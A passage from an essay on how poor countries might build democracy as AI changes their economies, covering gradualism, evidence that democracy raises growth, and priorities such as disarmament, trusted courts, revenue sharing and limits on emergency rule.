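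Carothers prefers gradualism, which means starting on democracy now but in small steps. He makes an exception for countries where the state has collapsed, which need some basic order first. His position is fairly close to that of Mansfield and Snyder, who want institutions early but don't recommend supporting dictators indefinitely.

AI weakens the case for waiting. South Korea's military rulers built schools and industries partly because they needed skilled workers to compete with the North. An autocrat who could buy cognitive work from abroad with money from minerals would have less reason to educate anyone.

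There is also evidence that democracy helps poor countries to develop. Von Knebel cites a finding that income per person rises by about 20% after democratisation. It comes from *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson, who studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Because dictatorships often fall during economic crises, a simple before-and-after comparison could make an ordinary recovery look like an effect of democracy. They therefore compared countries with similar recent growth, only some of which democratised. They also used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would democratise.

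The gain builds up over about 25 years, at roughly 0.7% a year. It was similar at different levels of development, which is good evidence against the idea that democracy holds back growth in poor countries. The gain seems to come through more investment, more schooling and better health, so the evidence may be a weaker guide to a future in which machines do the work that schooling used to prepare people for.

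In reply to the advocates of waiting, Boix says he thinks authoritarian governments are highly unlikely to repair the harm from the shock itself, especially if AI leaves the ruling class unharmed, because they lack the pressure that elections create to repair harm to voters. Autocrats do sometimes respond to public anger, as when China abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks of the November 2022 protests. But a ruler who responds only to the threat of unrest will respond less as surveillance improves.

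### What to build first

Where armed groups still control territory, disarming them comes before a national election. Dawn Brancati and Jack Snyder found in *Time to Kill* (2013) that early elections after civil wars made renewed fighting more likely. The risk was lower where fighters had disarmed, peacekeepers were present or the rivals shared power. In Liberia, the United Nations disarmed about 100,000 people before the 2005 election.

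The next priority is courts and election commissions that both sides trust. Malawi is one of the poorest countries in the world, but in 2020 its judges annulled a presidential election because of widespread irregularities, and soldiers protected the demonstrators who had demanded this. The opposition candidate won the new vote, then lost the 2025 election and conceded. Courts and election commissions cost little compared with an army or a data centre, so poverty is a weak reason for not having them.

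A country can also decide how to share income from machines before there is much of it. After the violence of 2007–08, Kenya adopted a constitution that guarantees its 47 counties at least 15% of national revenue. A party that loses the presidency can still govern counties and pay for clinics, so it has less reason to fight over the presidency. Similar rules for sharing taxes on AI or data centres would be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will benefit.

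Collecting those taxes requires skilled officials and a legal right to tax foreign companies on local sales. The World Bank suggests that AI could help governments collect taxes and run social programmes, which would be a cheap way to build state capacity. But a secret police force could also use the tax and social programme records, so there should first be a law on who may search them and a court willing to enforce it.

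Rich but polarised countries already have capable states, so they need different reforms. Germany's example suggests limiting how long a president can govern by emergency decree without parliament's consent.

Any plan that delays national elections needs a fixed date for them, along with local elections, a free press and independent courts in the meantime. Without these, leaders can use a temporary delay to stay in power. South Sudan became independent in 2011, and its leaders have postponed its first national election several times since 2015.
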